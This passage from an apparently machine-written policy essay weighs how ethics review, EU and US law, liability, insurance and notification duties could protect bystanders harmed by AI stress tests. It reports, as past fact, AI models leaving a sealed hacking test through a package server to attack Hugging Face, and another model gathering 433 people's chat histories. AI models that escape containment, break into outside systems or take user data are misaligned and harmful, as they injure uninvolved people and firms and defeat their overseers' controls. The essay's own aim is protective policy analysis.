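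*Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) makes a different objection. It argues that the burden of prior review is justified because treating participants humanely can conflict with good experimental design, and that conflict has led to serious abuses. Researchers, it argues, have no similar motive to mistreat bystanders. That is often true in medicine, where researchers usually learn nothing from infecting a participant's neighbours. But exposing outsiders can make an AI test more realistic, so testers have the same kind of motive that made review necessary for participants.

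Many researchers also worry about overreach, since boards already have too much to do and the number of people a study might affect has no obvious limit. *Looking Beyond the IRB*, which discusses harm to groups, argues for other safeguards rather than a wider remit for an "overburdened and under-resourced" system. SACHRP takes the worry seriously but doesn't think it excuses ignoring outsiders. It says boards should rely on specialists where they exist. Many institutions already have a radiation safety committee and a biosafety committee, which considers laboratory workers and the surrounding public.

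At the 2021 workshop that OHRP summarised, Resnik warned that if ethics boards didn't review risks to outsiders, an institution's lawyers and risk managers would, and they might block important research to protect the institution. Hausman thought the objections to using boards were powerful, but he asked what other institution could review these risks.

### A panel for the difficult cases

After the Zika panel finished its work, Seema Shah and several other members proposed in 2018 that the agencies that fund research should also arrange the review of contentious risks. Shah complained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for protecting bystanders.

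Under the proposal, funders would build a national database of ethicists, scientists, doctors, policy experts and patient representatives. The funders would also screen research proposals and flag any that pose either a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, or a contentious risk combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. A small group drawn from the database would then examine each flagged proposal, advise on whether the study had merit and what precautions it needed, and publish its opinion.

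This meets two of Hausman's objections. A national pool of reviewers could develop consistent standards, and its members could be experts in the particular danger. Publishing the opinions would also let outsiders criticise them. The opinions would still be only advice, but a funder that ignored a public warning would find it awkward to explain why a bystander had been harmed.

Eyal, Lipsitch and colleagues also favoured a procedural approach in *Risk to study nonparticipants*. Settling the procedure first is attractive because people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable may still agree on who should decide. But a panel with no standard has to invent one for each case, and applicants can't tell in advance what it will allow.

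Ethics boards generally decline to review risks to society, according to CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*, so Stanford University has created a separate review for those risks. Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* explains that researchers applying for funding have to consider how their work might harm society and how they could reduce the harm.

A hacking test has both of Shah's warning signs. The firms it endangers can do little to protect themselves, and its value depends on whether anyone acts on the result. But the largest AI developers pay for their own tests, so no outside funder can stop them. A panel for AI tests would need another source of power, most obviously a law that forbids certain tests without the panel's approval.

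### Why a hacking test never reaches a board

American research rules protect a person as a research subject only if an investigator obtains information or samples by interacting with them, or uses private information that identifies them. The Active Site trial went to an ethics board because it studied people, but a hacking test like OpenAI's studies only a model.

Daniel Nelson, who formerly oversaw human research at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the 2021 workshop older examples of the same gap. In one, scientists attach air monitors to tractors to find out what farmers breathe. They collect no data about the farmers themselves, so the official subject of the study is arguably the air around the tractor. According to OHRP, Nelson thought that more than half of his examples fell outside the rules and that many of the rest would qualify for exemptions.

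The 433 people in the notes of Anthropic's model probably wouldn't count as research subjects, because the model collected their chat histories but nobody was studying them. SACHRP holds that even collecting information about outsiders doesn't make them subjects if the only purpose is to find out what risk they faced. Anthropic could therefore examine the records to see whom it had harmed without making those people subjects. This is sensible, but it leaves them outside the system that protects research subjects, both before and after the harm.

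The main federal rules also apply only to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. A private laboratory using its own money usually doesn't need a board's review, even when it studies people, unless another law or its own policy requires it. So widening the definition of a research subject would not be enough to bring most stress tests before a board.

### Who approves the tests now

The tester usually approves the risk itself. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the gpt-oss study, and its on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the hacking test could continue. AISI decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

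OpenAI now requires safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a model in this test cannot reach an outside system". The writer breaks the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. The parts might be that the test machines have only one connection to the rest of the network, that the model can't take control of whatever is at the other end, and that staff would notice if it did.

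Setting out the argument like this makes mistakes easier to find, but a safety case is worth much less if nobody has a reason to look for them. A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have had to explain why a skilled hacker couldn't get out through the server that supplied software packages. A hostile reader might have found that explanation weak, but a colleague who also wanted the test to go ahead might not have.

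Paying outsiders to review tests doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* cites a survey of 893 ethics board members at 100 American academic institutions. In the previous year, 36% had at least one relationship with industry, and they told their boards about only two-thirds of them. Nearly a third of those who reported conflicts took part in the reviews anyway.

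Researchers may also shop around for a lenient board when boards compete for their business. *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* describes how Basel, in Switzerland, responded to a scandal by giving each board exclusive jurisdiction, so applicants couldn't choose another. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the new regulations because the boards perform a public function. AI laboratories can currently choose their outside evaluators and set the terms of access. METR's reviewers have criticised laboratories in public, but a laboratory that disliked their criticism could choose a different evaluator next time.

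An outside reviewer needn't approve every test run. Jonathan Kimmelman, another member of the Zika panel, proposed at the 2021 workshop that a board ask whether there is a risk to bystanders and whether an effective body is already managing it. The board would examine the researchers' plan and have them revise it only if no such body was managing the risk. A reviewer of AI tests could approve a type of sealed environment once, check that it can still contain the model when a stronger one is tested, and spend most of its time on tests with an open connection.

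### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act (2024) doesn't apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and any test still has to comply with other EU law.

It is unclear whether the exclusion still covers a test when the system escapes, or whether the escape makes it real-world testing. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI planned a test in a sealed environment, which fits the exclusion, but its models then attacked a real company. The definition seems to favour OpenAI because it describes deliberate real-world tests. Even a hacking test on the open internet may not meet it, unless hacking is the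 system's intended purpose.

The exclusion also ends when a model goes on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* identifies the two models that attacked Hugging Face as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exclusion might cover the unreleased model but not Sol. It would be strange for the law to treat them differently, since they worked on the same attack.

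The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It does not set a numerical limit on the risk that this testing may impose on outsiders.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October 2026 how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the research exclusion exempts the tests from the Act. On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine would not compensate anyone whose data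 a company's models took.

### What American law covers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. According to Lieu's office, the bill is meant to ensure that developers of the most powerful systems can slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after a "covered incident".

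Incidents covered by the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) include a system interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. But the Act excludes all of these if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger the Act's new power.

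The bill defines red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing, as testing in a controlled environment, so a test arguably stops being red-teaming when the model leaves that environment. It could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, because a planned hacking exercise with thousands of runs is hard to describe as unstructured. The text is dated July 13, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of Hugging Face. They may have wanted to spare testers from reporting every simulated disaster, which is reasonable. Limiting the exception to events whose effects stay inside the controlled environment would do that while still requiring testers to report real break-ins.

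The bill has other gaps for bystanders. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology and exempts organisations that use it only for academic or non-commercial purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover an institute like AISI. It also may not cover a research model that its developer never offers to anyone else. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to Homeland Security but wouldn't have to tell the victims, and the non-public details would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, but none of this money would go to the victims.

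Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill isn't law yet. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends, Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Rand Paul blocked a separate Senate bill from John Kennedy, as Bolt reported with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026).

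The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, doesn't need a new statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is legally unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is close to the ratio account but gives extra weight to whether the victims could protect themselves. People whose chat histories a model copied from an unrelated service clearly couldn't have protected themselves. But the FTC would have to show that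 the injury was substantial and came from the company's practices, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this rule. As of early December it had announced no findings.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims can also sue for negligence, but they have to show that the tester was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. The records that would prove this are mostly on the tester's computers. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, which may be most of what a small firm suffers in a break-in.

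Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. A builder who uses dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew did everything properly. If strict liability applied to AI tests, a victim would still have to show that the test caused the loss, so testers would need to keep their logs.

The two rules can also lead a laboratory to different decisions about whether to run a test. In the earlier example, 10,000 runs had an expected harm of $0.8 million to outsiders and an expected benefit of $5 million to the public. If the laboratory expects to gain $0.5 million, the negligence rule lets it run the test, because a careful laboratory pays nothing for the harm. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $0.8 million to gain $0.5 million, so it cancels a test that was expected to do much more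 good than harm.

This is a real drawback of strict liability, but a government that wants the result can pay part of the cost. In this example, a little over $0.3 million would be enough. If the test would benefit only the laboratory, strict liability rightly stops it, while negligence lets it go ahead. Testers are usually the only people who know how much they expect to gain, so it makes sense for them to face the cost of the harm when they decide whether to run a test.

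Strict liability for defective products won't ensure that bystanders harmed by stress tests are compensated. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software. But it compensates people, not companies, and it excludes models that their developers never put on the market or into service.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A right to damages is worthless if the tester can't pay, so many countries require insurance in medicine. EU rules require clinical trials to have insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement for compensating injured participants. Under the weaker American rules, researchers running a study with more than minimal risk must tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but they don't have to provide either. Both sets of rules cover participants, so a partner infected by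 a volunteer may have to rely on the ordinary courts.

The Tuskegee study offers a precedent for compensating people harmed by research in which they were not subjects. For the study, the US Public Health Service left Black men's syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Starting in 1975, according to SACHRP, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result.

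| Arrangement | What the victim has to show | Who pays | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm, its cause and carelessness | The careless party | Most accidental injuries |
| Strict liability | Harm and its cause | Whoever ran the activity | Blasting in the United States |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule requires | An insurer, out of premiums | Clinical trials in the EU |
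| No-fault fund | Harm and a link to the activity | Everyone who pays into the fund | Vaccine injuries in the United States |

Compulsory insurance would give someone other than the tester a financial interest in containment. An insurer could inspect the sandbox and charge more for an open connection. But it would have trouble setting the price, because the confidence interval from Anthropic's July review ran from 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. At $2 million per incident, the expected cost of 10,000 runs would be anywhere from $80,000 to $1.2 million. A laboratory paying a fixed premium would also have less reason to be careful, so the policy should require it to pay the first part of each loss.

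No-fault funds pay victims faster. The United States has one for injuries from routine vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A similar fund for AI tests could be cheap. If tests caused 20 break-ins a year at $2 million each, as in an earlier example, and testers made 5 million runs a year, a charge of $8 per run would cover the $40 million. The fund could also pay victims who know that a test harmed them but can't prove who ran it. However, careful testers would subsidise reckless ones unless the charge depended on the type of test and the tester's record.

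The best combination for ordinary break-ins is probably strict liability with compulsory insurance, plus a small fund for cases in which nobody can identify the tester or the tester can't pay. A small firm harmed by a break-in shouldn't have to work out which company misconfigured the network, so where a laboratory and a contractor both contributed to the harm, the victim should be able to claim the full amount from either and leave them to split the cost.

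None of these arrangements is enough when the possible harm has no limit. A laboratory with assets of $100 billion has the same amount to lose whether it causes $200 billion of harm or $20 trillion, so the prospect of greater liability doesn't make it more careful. American nuclear operators have to buy private insurance and share the cost if an accident at any plant exceeds that coverage, but even that pool has a limit. Tests that could cause harm on this scale need approval beforehand, because compensation can't be relied on to deter the harm or cover it.

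### Telling the victims

Most data breach laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's data protection rules, for example, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. This works badly when an AI test causes the breach, because the tester may know about it long before the company does.

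The tester should therefore have the first duty to notify the victim. A useful notice would cover when the model got in, what it read or changed, which credentials it took and whether the tester still has copies. The tester should send it as soon as it has identified the victim and add details later, because a company whose passwords were stolen needs to change them before anyone finishes investigating. If the company doesn't reply, the tester could ask a data protection regulator or a national cybersecurity agency to reach it and its users.

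Research ethics provides only part of a model for telling bystanders about risks and harm. Kimmelman wanted researchers to track and report harm to outsiders, and American rules already require reports of unexpected problems to the ethics board and the government, but not to the outsiders. SACHRP would let boards decide whether to inform outsiders about a risk, since telling them may be impractical or may hurt the participant, for example by revealing an HIV diagnosis. A hacking test has no participant whose privacy is at stake, so protecting a participant is not a reason to withhold the information.

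Requiring testers to pay for harm could make them less willing to look for victims, because every victim they find may cost them money. Anthropic's incidents became known only because it searched its own records. A law that made testers liable without requiring them to search would favor those who didn't. Testers should have to check their records after every test that could have reached the outside, let an independent reviewer repeat part of the search, and pay a much larger penalty for harm they concealed than for harm they reported.
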